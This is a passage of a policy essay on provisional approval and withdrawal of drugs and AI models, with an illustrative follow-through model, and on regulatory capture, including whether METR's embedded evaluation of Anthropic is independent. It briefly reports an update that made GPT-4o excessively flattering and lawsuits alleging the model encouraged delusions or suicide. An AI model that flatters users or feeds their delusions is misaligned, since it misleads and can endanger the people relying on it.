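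The newest count is more encouraging, because most of the delays are a matter of months. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026. The median delay was about 4.6 months, and seven were more than a year late. This does not prove that the number has fallen since 2022, because HHS OIG counted applications rather than individual requirements. An overdue trial can also leave the list because the company gives up the approval.

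Follow-up can fail after an ordinary approval too. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its own experts objected that the safety data were limited. The agency required a further safety study of 300 patients, which was meant to measure liver damage among other side effects. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the company had enrolled only 21 patients by the autumn of 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

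Tavneos is not typical. RAPS describes an analysis of 88 trials that companies owed on drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, of which 76 were complete by the end of 2023. That is a good completion rate, but it does not show how many were on time. According to RAPS, FDA figures show that 30 per cent of all open required studies were behind schedule in the 2023 fiscal year.

### Europe's annual renewals

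Europe's yearly renewals should make follow-up easier to enforce, because permission can lapse, without anyone revoking it, if a company fails to produce its evidence.

For a long time, European officials simply renewed conditional authorisations each year. In its review of the first ten years, the EMA counted 30 such authorisations up to mid-2016. Companies had supplied the missing evidence for 11, after four years on average, and had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. The other 17 were still provisional, and regulators had not revoked any. Many of the 17 were recent, so the figures don't prove that regulators were lax, but they do show that yearly renewal can become a formality.

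Europe has since refused some renewals, though with difficulty. Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, won a conditional authorisation in 2014, but two later trials missed their main goals. The EMA's committee recommended against renewal in September 2023 and confirmed its recommendation in January 2024. Families of boys with the disease campaigned to keep the drug. The European Commission, which makes the final decision, asked the committee to reconsider in May 2024. The committee again recommended against renewal, and the Commission ended the authorisation in March 2025, eighteen months after the first recommendation.

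### Makena, from 2011 to 2023

HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and found reasons for concern in three. Axios (2025) names them as Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease, Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and Makena to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers. Aduhelm and Makena have left the market, and the confirmatory trial of Exondys 51 is late.

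Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011. In the main trial, of 463 women, 37 per cent of those who took the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent of those on a placebo. The date of birth was a surrogate endpoint for the babies' health, which was what parents and doctors cared about. The trial was too small to show whether the hormone made babies healthier.

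Pharmacists had mixed the same hormone for years at about $10 to $20 a dose. KV Pharmaceutical, which held the approval, priced its version at $1,500, then cut the price to $690 after doctors and politicians protested.

The confirmatory trial had started in 2009, before the approval, but did not finish until 2018. American medical societies recommended the hormone, so few American women at high risk would accept a one-in-three chance of a placebo. The company recruited mostly in Russia and Ukraine, and only 391 of the 1,708 women were in the United States.

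The results came out in March 2019. Among women on the hormone, 11.0 per cent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent on the placebo. Serious illness or death affected 5.6 per cent of babies in the hormone group and 5.0 per cent in the placebo group. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

AMAG, which owned Makena by then, objected that the women in the trial had a lower risk of premature birth than its American patients. The objection was scientifically fair and may explain why the outside advisers voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019. But the early approval had helped create the problem, since the trial enrolled so few Americans partly because they could already get the drug.

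According to RAPS, the FDA's drug centre sought to withdraw Makena's approval in October 2020. The company had a right to a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market. In March 2023 Covis, the drug's latest owner, offered to stop selling it but asked for several months to wind down. The FDA refused and ended the approval on 6 April 2023. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026) gives the same date.

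Makena had been on sale for twelve years, eight before anyone knew the trial's result and four after. Better enforcement of deadlines would have shortened only the first period.

### Avastin and Zepzelca

Pink Sheet's *The ABCs Of Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* lists Avastin among at least six early cases of a drug losing accelerated approval. The FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer in February 2008, after a trial in which it delayed tumour growth by about five and a half months. Two later trials found a much shorter delay and no improvement in survival, and the drug could cause severe bleeding and heart problems. Advisers voted 12 to 1 in July 2010 to remove breast cancer from the label. The manufacturer, Genentech, appealed, and women who believed that Avastin was keeping them alive spoke at the hearing in June 2011. The FDA commissioner ended the breast cancer approval that November.

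European regulators reviewed mostly the same trials and kept a breast cancer use for Avastin, so some of the delay in such cases comes from real disagreement about the evidence. Even a regulator that had promised to withdraw every drug after a disappointing trial would have had to decide whether Avastin's results were disappointing enough to qualify.

Withdrawal can happen quickly when the company cooperates, as with Zepzelca. The FDA approved it in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown after earlier chemotherapy. A first large trial, which combined a lower dose with another drug, failed that December, so the company needed a second, which randomly assigned 724 patients. Median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 with ordinary chemotherapy (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Jazz Pharmaceuticals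 announced the failure on 12 June 2026, and the FDA withdrew its approval for this use on 30 September, less than four months later.

Jazz had an easier choice than the owners of Makena. The FDA had approved Zepzelca for another group of lung cancer patients in October 2025, so the company could give up one use and keep selling the drug. Even in this easier case, patients took the drug for six years before anyone knew it did not outperform the older treatment.

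### Why approvals stick

A company earns money from a provisional drug while the trial is running. If a drug brings in $300 million a year and will probably fail its trial, each year of delay is worth up to $300 million to the company. If the drug will probably succeed, the company has less to fear from the result, but finishing early may add few sales. Drugs with accelerated approval had 26 per cent more price increases over ten years than other medicines, according to an analysis by GoodRx, a website that helps patients find discounts (Michigan Public, 2022). This shows that provisional status has not held prices back, though it does not prove that any company slowed a trial on purpose.

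Weak drugs also take longer to confirm. Tibau and colleagues found that cancer drugs with a low score for apparent benefit at the time of accelerated approval took a median of 3.8 years to reach regular approval, compared with 2.4 years for the rest. Drugs whose labels carried the FDA's most serious safety warning took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 for those without one. A weak effect takes more patients and more time to measure, so a slow trial does not necessarily mean bad faith.

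A trial also becomes harder to run once the drug is on sale, because patients who join may get the placebo when they could get the drug from a doctor. Patients who do enrol may later leave for the same reason. Ocaliva, a treatment for a rare liver disease, won accelerated approval in 2016, and some patients in the placebo group of its confirmatory trial left to take the commercial product. Their departure made the two groups harder to compare, and the trial ended early without confirming a benefit. IntuitionLabs dates the drug's withdrawal from the American market to November 2025.

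Drugs can be widely used before they lose provisional approval. RAPS's *Study* describes research on three drugs that lost approval for certain cancers after failed trials. While the approvals lasted, more than a quarter of patients with those cancers received one of the drugs instead of standard treatment. Naci and colleagues found that 17 per cent of the Medicare patients in their study, about 30,000 people, had taken cancer drugs for uses that later lost approval.

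Withdrawing a drug also hurts the agency politically. The public could see and sympathize with the women who testified for Avastin, some of whom may have done well on the drug, but nobody could identify the women who would avoid a heart attack because of the withdrawal. Officials attract more anger for removing a drug that patients believe in than for leaving a useless one on the market, and the company may contest a removal for years.

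These pressures delay withdrawals after failed trials. The cancer drugs described in The ASCO Post were withdrawn 1 to 47 months after the results were published. Doctors reacted faster. Use of one of these drugs, atezolizumab, in breast cancer was rising before the negative trial and fell afterwards by 28 patients per million. A published result can therefore protect many patients before officials act. Publication did less to protect women taking Makena, because doctors disagreed about whether the trial applied to these patients.

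### What Congress changed in 2022

In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm on such uncertain evidence that three of its advisers resigned. The approval led Congress to pass the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) in December 2022. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes the main changes. The FDA can require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, companies must report on their progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

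The FDA later explained that a trial is "under way" only if the company has started to enrol patients, has a target date consistent with a diligent trial, and can show progress towards it. According to the FDA's guidance on cancer drugs, the trial should start early because commercial sales could otherwise undermine enrolment.

Results from before this rule existed give it some support. Tibau and colleagues found that cancer uses with a trial already running at approval reached regular approval in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. The rule will probably achieve less than that gap suggests, because companies with money and a promising drug are more likely to start early and would probably finish sooner under any rule. The trial was also already running in 81 of the 102 cancer cases, as it was for Makena, so a requirement would have changed only about a fifth of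 those cases.

The new withdrawal procedure is largely untested. The FDA first used it in February 2024 against Pepaxto, a treatment for a blood cancer, according to AHA's *FDA withdraws accelerated approval of myeloma drug*. The agency had approved Pepaxto three years earlier, and the confirmatory trial had found more deaths among patients who took it. But the company had already stopped selling the drug in the United States, so the case is weak evidence of how the procedure would work against a company with large sales to protect.

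According to RAPS, the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 between 2013 and 2023. Most of this drop can't be due to FDORA, because it began before Congress passed that law. HHS OIG found that half of all withdrawals up to May 2022 had come since January 2021. In 2021 the FDA's cancer officials reviewed a group of approvals whose trials had not confirmed a benefit and called a public meeting about them. IntuitionLabs reports that four companies gave up approved uses before the meeting. The FDA achieved a good deal with the powers it already had once it was willing to press companies in public.

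FDORA may still prove important, since a drug that the FDA approved in 2023 with a three-year trial would have had its result only this year. But the agency still extends deadlines. It decided that the first confirmatory trial of the lung cancer drug Lumakras did not justify regular approval, but it left the provisional approval in place and asked for another trial by February 2028. By then the drug will have been on sale for almost seven years.

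### An illustrative model of approving first

A simple model shows how much depends on follow-through. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a product is bad with probability *q*. A good product yields a benefit *B* each year, and a bad one does harm *H* each year. The decisive study takes *T* years, after which people would use the product for another *L* years. If officials approve the product before the study, the company completes the study with probability *f*, and a bad result leads to withdrawal with probability *w*. If officials wait for the study, they get its result after *T* years and approve the product only if it is good.

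By approving first, officials give people the product *T* years earlier, which is worth *T*[(1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*] on average. They also risk leaving a bad product on the market for the following *L* years. It stays there unless the company does the study and officials act on it, so the chance that it stays is 1 − *fw*. The gain from approving first is therefore:

*T*[(1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*] − *q*(1 − *fw*)*HL*

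Suppose *q* is 0.4, *B* and *H* are both 1, *T* is three years and *L* is ten years. Early access then has an expected net benefit of 3 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.6, measured in years of benefit from a good product. The expected harm from failing to remove a bad product is 4 × (1 − *fw*). Approving first is therefore the better choice only if *fw* is above 0.85.

Suppose that companies complete 70 per cent of the studies and that 80 per cent of bad results lead to withdrawal. Together, these steps remove only 56 per cent of bad products. The harm is 1.76 and the gain is 0.6, so approving first loses 1.16. Even if both figures were 90 per cent, *fw* would be 0.81 and approving first would still lose a little.

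The result depends on the share of products that are bad. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 133 cancer uses that had either reached regular approval or lost approval, and 23 per cent had lost it. With *q* at 0.23 and the other numbers unchanged, approving first produces a net gain whenever *fw* is above about 0.30, and the gain is 0.61 when *fw* is 0.56. But the true share of bad drugs is probably higher than 23 per cent, because the FDA also gave regular approval to some uses without evidence that they helped patients live longer or better.

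The model may also understate the case for early approval. It assumes that a company refused early approval will still pay for the study, but a small company with no sales may abandon a good drug instead. It also leaves out doctors who stop prescribing a failed drug before officials remove it. In the other direction, *f* matters only when the product is bad, and trials of weak drugs take longer, so an average completion rate for all drugs will tend to overstate follow-through for the bad ones.

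### Users and businesses that depend on a model

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in minutes, which no drug company can do with pills in people's homes. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The company began to reverse the update within days, before many people had had time to get used to the new version.

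Removing GPT-4o itself was much harder. OpenAI took the model out of ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users treated GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and they protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. By November, several lawsuits alleged that the model had encouraged delusions or suicide. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day.

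Here the company wanted to discontinue the product and had no trial results to dispute, yet a small group of customers delayed its withdrawal by six months. A regulator who ordered the withdrawal would face opposition from those customers and perhaps a legal challenge from the company. Therefore, *w* is likely to be high in the first days after a release and to fall as people come to depend on the model.

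Businesses depend on models in a different way. Legion LegalTech went to court over the loss of Claude Fable 5 after the model had been on sale for only three days. A hospital that had used the imaginary model Heron for two years would have more to lose. Its staff might have built a tool on Heron that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and they would have to test the tool again on any replacement. If officials withdrew Heron because criminals were using it to break into networks, the hospital would lose a safe and useful tool for a reason unrelated to how the hospital used it.

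Officials can reduce the harm to customers by withdrawing one use instead of the whole model. The FDA withdrew its approval of Avastin for breast cancer but left the drug on sale for other cancers. An AI regulator could have Heron's developer switch off unattended programming, or limit it to customers whose identity the developer has checked, while the hospital's tool kept running. Officials will be more willing to act on unfavorable evidence if doing so doesn't also harm thousands of blameless customers.

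Dependence would also make the evidence harder to collect. Once every ward in the hospital uses Heron to check prescriptions, doctors may refuse to switch it off in half the wards for a study. The hospital would have to compare wards with and without Heron while introducing it.

### Open weights

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot later withdraw the model. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

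For open weights, then, *w* is close to zero. With the original numbers, approving first loses 3.4, even if the company completes every study it promised, because officials could discover their mistake but not reverse it. Without the possibility of withdrawal, approving first is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad model is below about 19 per cent. This threshold rests on the mild assumption that a bad model does no more harm in a year than a good one does good.

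Recall has limited use. An order could make the large hosting sites remove the model and stop cloud companies from running it for customers. The European Commission's power to have a provider recall a model could start that process. Most ordinary users would move to something else, which helps if the fault is, say, bad medical advice. Recall does little about a criminal who keeps a copy because the model can write attack software.

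A published model keeps the abilities it had on the day of release. Newer models will make it less attractive, but a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough. Better defences may make those abilities less dangerous over time. Until they do, a provisional release of open weights is effectively permanent because withdrawing approval does not remove the danger, so officials need the evidence before publication.

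### Models that companies replace within months

The best reason to think AI will escape the drug industry's problem is that most AI products, like GPT-6 Astra, last for months rather than ten years. A bad model that is gone within months can't do ten years of harm, even if no one orders its withdrawal.

The illustrative model supports this up to a point. If the study takes three months and customers then use the AI model for another three, approving before the study is better than waiting for it when *fw* is above 0.5, instead of 0.85. The table keeps *q* at 0.4 and *B* and *H* at 1, and its unit is still a year's benefit from a good product.

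| Situation | Study (*T*) | Later use (*L*) | Follow-through (*fw*) | Result of approving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect follow-through | 3 years | 10 years | 1 | Gains 0.60 |
| Companies do 70% of studies, officials act on 80% of bad results | 3 years | 10 years | 0.56 | Loses 1.16 |
| Open weights | 3 years | 10 years | 0 | Loses 3.40 |
| Hosted model replaced after six months | 3 months | 3 months | 0.56 | Gains 0.01 |

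If the company replaces the model before the study ends, whether officials follow through no longer matters for that model. They need only ask whether its expected benefits while on sale outweigh its expected harms. If the chance of a bad model is 40 per cent, the benefits outweigh the harms only when a bad model does less than one and a half times as much harm as a good one does good. A model that could help cause a mass poisoning easily fails that test, however soon its successor arrives.

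Replacing a model also doesn't remove a fault that the next model inherits. If Heron's developer trains each version by the same method and protects it with the same filter, a weakness in the filter may last for years even though a new version comes out every few months. In that case *L* is the life of the filter. Customers' dependence can carry over too, because a hospital that moves to the next version of Heron still relies on the same company.

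Rapid replacement also gives a developer an easy excuse for not finishing a study. Biogen stopped selling Aduhelm and ended its confirmatory trial, so patients and doctors never got the answer the FDA had asked for. An AI company could truthfully say every few months that it had retired the model under study. Officials should therefore tie the duty to finish a study to the developer and the feature being studied. If Heron's successor uses the same filter, for example, the developer should still have to finish the study of that filter.

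## Whether working closely with developers captures the regulator

Under developmental supervision, the officials who must press the developer to finish that study of its filter may have spent a year working with the engineers who built it. They will understand the filter better than a stranger would, but they may also like the engineers, depend on them for information or hope to work for the company one day. Critics of supervision expect such officials to go easy on the company. This is usually called regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's.

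### Money, information and outlook

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for those industries' benefit. Suppose a rule that keeps out new competitors costs 100 million customers $2 a year each and earns four companies $50 million each. Few customers will hear of the rule, but each company can afford to spend millions defending it. Politicians who want votes and donations will listen to the companies.

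Companies can also influence individual officials without bribing them, through the prospect of a job. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it lowered the quality of the patents.

Even an honest official who doesn't want a job at the company may need its help. The supervisor of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, can't make sense of millions of logs unless the engineers explain which ones matter. They will probably do so if she is friendly, but if she is hostile, they can give truthful answers that are narrow and weeks late. She may let a small fault pass so that they keep telling her about larger ones, and after a year of such decisions the company has much of the leniency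 it wanted.

James Kwak, a law professor, has described a subtler process that he calls cultural capture. People accept an argument more readily from someone they know, or someone they see as part of their own group or higher in status. Kwak was writing about financial regulators in the years before the 2008 crisis. Many of them sincerely shared the bankers' belief that markets would control their own risks, so a ban on taking industry jobs would not have changed their minds.

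### What counts as proof

People allege capture far more often than they prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, compare much of the evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which makes the son a suspect but would not convict him. Scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the commission that regulated railroads, because it would increasingly take the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney was only making a prediction.

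They ask anyone who alleges capture to do the following:

1. Say what the public interest required, clearly enough that somebody else could show the claim to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

An industry's gain from a rule is not enough to show that the industry captured the regulator, because almost any rule makes somebody richer. Officials may have made a mistake, or the rule may serve both the public and the industry.

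Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will cause them to miss some real cases. This requirement is especially ill-suited to cultural capture, because if an official gradually adopts the engineers' view over a year of working with them, the public may lose out even though nobody at the company planned it. For AI, it is therefore worth asking both whether a company captured its regulator in the strict sense and whether closeness made the regulator worse at its job.

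Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be if regulation were abolished or started again, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. Suppose a supervisor could prevent $10 billion of harm a year but prevents only $7 billion because of the industry's influence. That is weak capture, and abolishing the supervisor would cost the public $7 billion a year. Carpenter and Moss expect weak capture to be fairly common.

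### The FDA and Biogen

The well-documented case closest to co-development is Aduhelm, the Alzheimer's drug whose approval led Congress to tighten the rules on confirmatory trials. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested that neither would succeed. When more data came in, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, while the other still showed no benefit. FDA and Biogen staff then worked together for months to interpret the results.

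After an investigation, staff of two House committees reported in December 2022 that the FDA and the company had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in the year from July 2019. The true number is unknown because the FDA had not kept proper records of its informal contacts. The staff also criticised the briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers, which the agency and the company had spent months writing together. The FDA and a company usually write separate documents.

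The FDA's own statisticians disagreed with the favourable view of the trials. In November 2020, ten of the eleven advisers voted against treating the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The agency approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021, using accelerated approval on the grounds that the drug removed a protein called amyloid from the brain. It had not asked the advisers to consider approval on that basis.

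An internal FDA review acknowledged that the collaboration had exceeded the norm in some respects. The agency defended frequent contact with companies as part of its job and said it had based its decision on the science.

Biogen clearly wanted this outcome and worked for it, so much of Carpenter and Moss's standard is met. It is less certain that Biogen's efforts caused the outcome, because patients' groups were also pleading for a treatment and some officials may have believed in the drug from the start. But the case is strong evidence against letting the same officials help a company make its argument and then judge that argument, because outsiders had no good way to tell whether their judgement was sound.

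### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it authorise some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees while they did the FAA's checks.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' command. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the plane's tail surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and each activation relied on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings set off the software in two crashes that killed 346 people in total.

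The House transportation committee's investigators reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and had found the result catastrophic. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about this and did not tell the FAA. Boeing also had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 company survey that the investigators obtained, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

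Much of this happened because officials were too far away. Capture does not explain what the FAA's specialists missed because Boeing hid it from them, and an official who had worked alongside the software team might have learned of the simulator test. But the investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. In one instance, the specialists wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart. That looks much more like capture, and it happened among managers, who were less involved in the technical details than the specialists were.

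Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA a say in who could act as a representative and by restricting the delegation of approval for novel, safety-critical features until officials had reviewed them. AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate, because most people who know how to test frontier models work for companies that sell them.

### Examiners who work inside banks

The largest American banks have had teams of examiners working in their offices for years. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its examiners had not done more. Beim interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed and reported in 2009 that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. One employee said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Examiners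 thought a friendly manner would get them more information, although the law already entitled them to it.

Beim's report describes well how examiners can come to depend on a bank for information and share its outlook. It is weaker as proof of capture, because it relies on what employees said about their colleagues and does not compare decisions at banks with and without resident teams. Examiners elsewhere also missed the financial crisis.

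Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, went wrong in a different way. Seven weeks after the failure, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review showing that supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr concluded that supervisors had not understood how serious the problems were and had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

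Barr blamed this partly on a change of policy in Washington. A 2018 law and the rules that followed relaxed requirements for banks of this size, and staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The bank's chief executive had urged Congress in 2015 to make such a change. If this was capture, it was the kind Stigler described, in which companies persuade politicians to weaken the rules, and keeping examiners at a distance would not have prevented it.

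The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work and had an interest in blaming a law and previous leaders. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, also found that supervisors had identified problems and failed to escalate them.

### Banks that received more attention

Investigators study disasters, so their reports can't show how often close supervision prevents one. The best evidence on that question comes from Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), who found in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* that banks receiving more attention from supervisors had less risky loans and steadier earnings, without lower growth or profits.

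Supervisors spend more time on large and troubled banks, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would misleadingly make supervision look harmful, much as counting only deaths would make hospitals look dangerous. Hirtle and colleagues therefore needed banks that received extra attention for a reason unrelated to their risk.

They found one in the Federal Reserve's division into twelve districts, each with its own staff of supervisors. The boundaries go back to the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. The biggest banks in each district get the most attention, but their size varies widely between districts. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion would rank near the top in St Louis but much lower in New York.

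Hirtle and colleagues first checked whether supervisors gave a bank more attention because it ranked among the largest in its district. They defined the top banks as each district's five largest, plus any others nearly as big as the fifth. Using supervisors' confidential time records from 2006 to 2014, they found that these banks received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and supervisory ratings would predict. They then matched each top bank with similar banks in other districts that were not among the largest there, and compared the results.

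The share of troubled loans was roughly 15 to 25 per cent lower at the top-ranked banks. The reduction in risk was greater during downturns, when a failure does the most damage. A 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent drop in earnings volatility. For default risk, that drop was equivalent to an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital.

Banks that had more contact with supervisors took less risk, the opposite of what we would expect if contact usually led supervisors to protect banks. Hirtle and colleagues also cite research that found banks became riskier and less profitable when supervisors' local offices closed. Regulators rarely close an office to please one bank, so this is useful evidence about the effect of distance itself.

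The method's main weakness is that being big in a small district could affect a bank in other ways. A leading local bank may face less competition and so have less need to take risks. The researchers tried to account for this but acknowledge they can't rule it out. They also can't say which of the supervisors' actions produced the effect. All three researchers worked for the New York Fed, which has a stake in the answer.

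A more important limit for AI is that the comparison left out the very largest banks, because no similar bank existed elsewhere. Examiners work on site at these banks, and they are the ones Beim was asked about. Frontier AI companies are more like them than like a $20 billion bank in St Louis, because each is enormous, unusual and able to pay far more than its supervisor can. The banking evidence therefore supports giving AI developers more attention, but leaves open whether officials should work in their offices.

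### Whether METR is independent of Anthropic

When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he named METR as an example and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not.

Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

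METR's financial ties to AI companies are harder to trace. METR does not take cash from the companies for its work, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Gyges also traces a chain of donations linking METR to investors in Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large charitable grant-maker, have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR emerged and a programme at the RAND Corporation that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

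Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Because Anthropic invited METR in, it can also ask METR to leave.

METR's account of its terms with Anthropic eases some of the concern about capture. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the free tokens mostly for data analysis in its autumn assessment of research speed. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably do without Anthropic's tokens. After Anthropic commented on the October review of misalignment risk, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor wording changes and improved some of the methodology but did not change their conclusions.

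The terms for the six evaluators now at Anthropic are better than those for METR's earlier work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

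METR has also used its access to criticise Anthropic in public, which is the best evidence that it has not been captured. But it has not yet had to deliver a verdict that would keep an Anthropic product off the market, and mild criticism may even help the company by making the arrangement look credible.

A shared outlook is a more plausible danger than money. People at METR and Anthropic often come from the same small community and worry about the same risks. An evaluator from that community may look very hard for signs that a model resists human control but give less thought to whether Anthropic should be building its models so quickly. Cotra doubts that the field has settled ways to measure these risks. Without them, evaluators have to rely more on judgement, so their backgrounds matter more.

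Gyges's objection about authority is correct but applies more to Amodei's comparison than to METR. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement in which METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. An evaluator that a company invites in can provide valuable information without being a regulator, as long as politicians don't treat its work as a reason to do without one.

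Pay creates a risk of capture for any evaluator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that evaluators who do the same work alongside company staff for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one. METR's $71 million would cover $400,000 salaries for 35 people for about five years, if it spent the money on nothing else. A government agency bound by civil-service pay would find it much harder to offer such salaries, and even METR could not match what companies pay their best engineers.

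### Rules that companies ask for

Some critics think AI companies have already begun to capture regulation by proposing it. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering, and said the resulting state rules were hurting start-ups. Karpf, who has different politics and wants tougher government enforcement, thinks that Amodei's concern is sincere but that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic by making competitors adopt tests and audits it already uses.

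Economists have made the same argument about other industries. Once large textile companies had paid to meet American limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes to the rule. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because the public likes it or because American laws are hard to change.

By their standard, the charge against Anthropic is unproven. The company does act with intent, and it would gain if rivals had to bear costs it already bears. But its proposal exempts small developers, which counts against the claim that it aims to keep start-ups out. Critics would also have to show that the rules serve the public badly. Independent tests of whether AI systems help with biological weapons don't become a bad idea because a company that can afford them supports them.

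Suspicion is more useful when directed at particular clauses. For example, the two optional limits Anthropic suggests on an agency's power to block a release would protect Anthropic and its competitors, and legislators should ask who else the limits would protect.

### Capture at the gate

Validation may not protect a regulator from capture, though its supporters sometimes say that the regulator's distance from developers does. The usual models for licensing AI are the FDA and the FAA, which were the regulators in the Aduhelm and 737 MAX cases. A company that needs a licence has more reason to influence the regulator than one that only receives advice, and it will seek meetings long before the formal decision.

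Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, also a gatekeeper, comes closest to meeting their standard for proof of capture. The board decided which American airlines could fly which routes, and it admitted no new major national carrier in the forty years before Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. Even here, Carpenter and Moss think the evidence of what the airlines did to bring this about is incomplete.

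Politicians can also capture a review of finished products. In 2011 the FDA's scientists and its commissioner concluded that a morning-after pill was safe to sell without a prescription to girls of any age. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled them. A federal judge later found that the decision was politically motivated and had no scientific justification. The reviews of AI models in 2026 gave officials much more discretion, because the government had published no criteria that a judge could hold them to.

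One real advantage of a gate is that granting or refusing a licence is a single visible act, and a journalist or a court can ask for the reasons. A supervisor makes hundreds of small decisions, many of them in conversation, so a favour to a developer is harder to detect. This is a reason to make supervisors keep better records. Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened between the FDA and Biogen only because some of it was in writing.

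### Which remedies have evidence behind them

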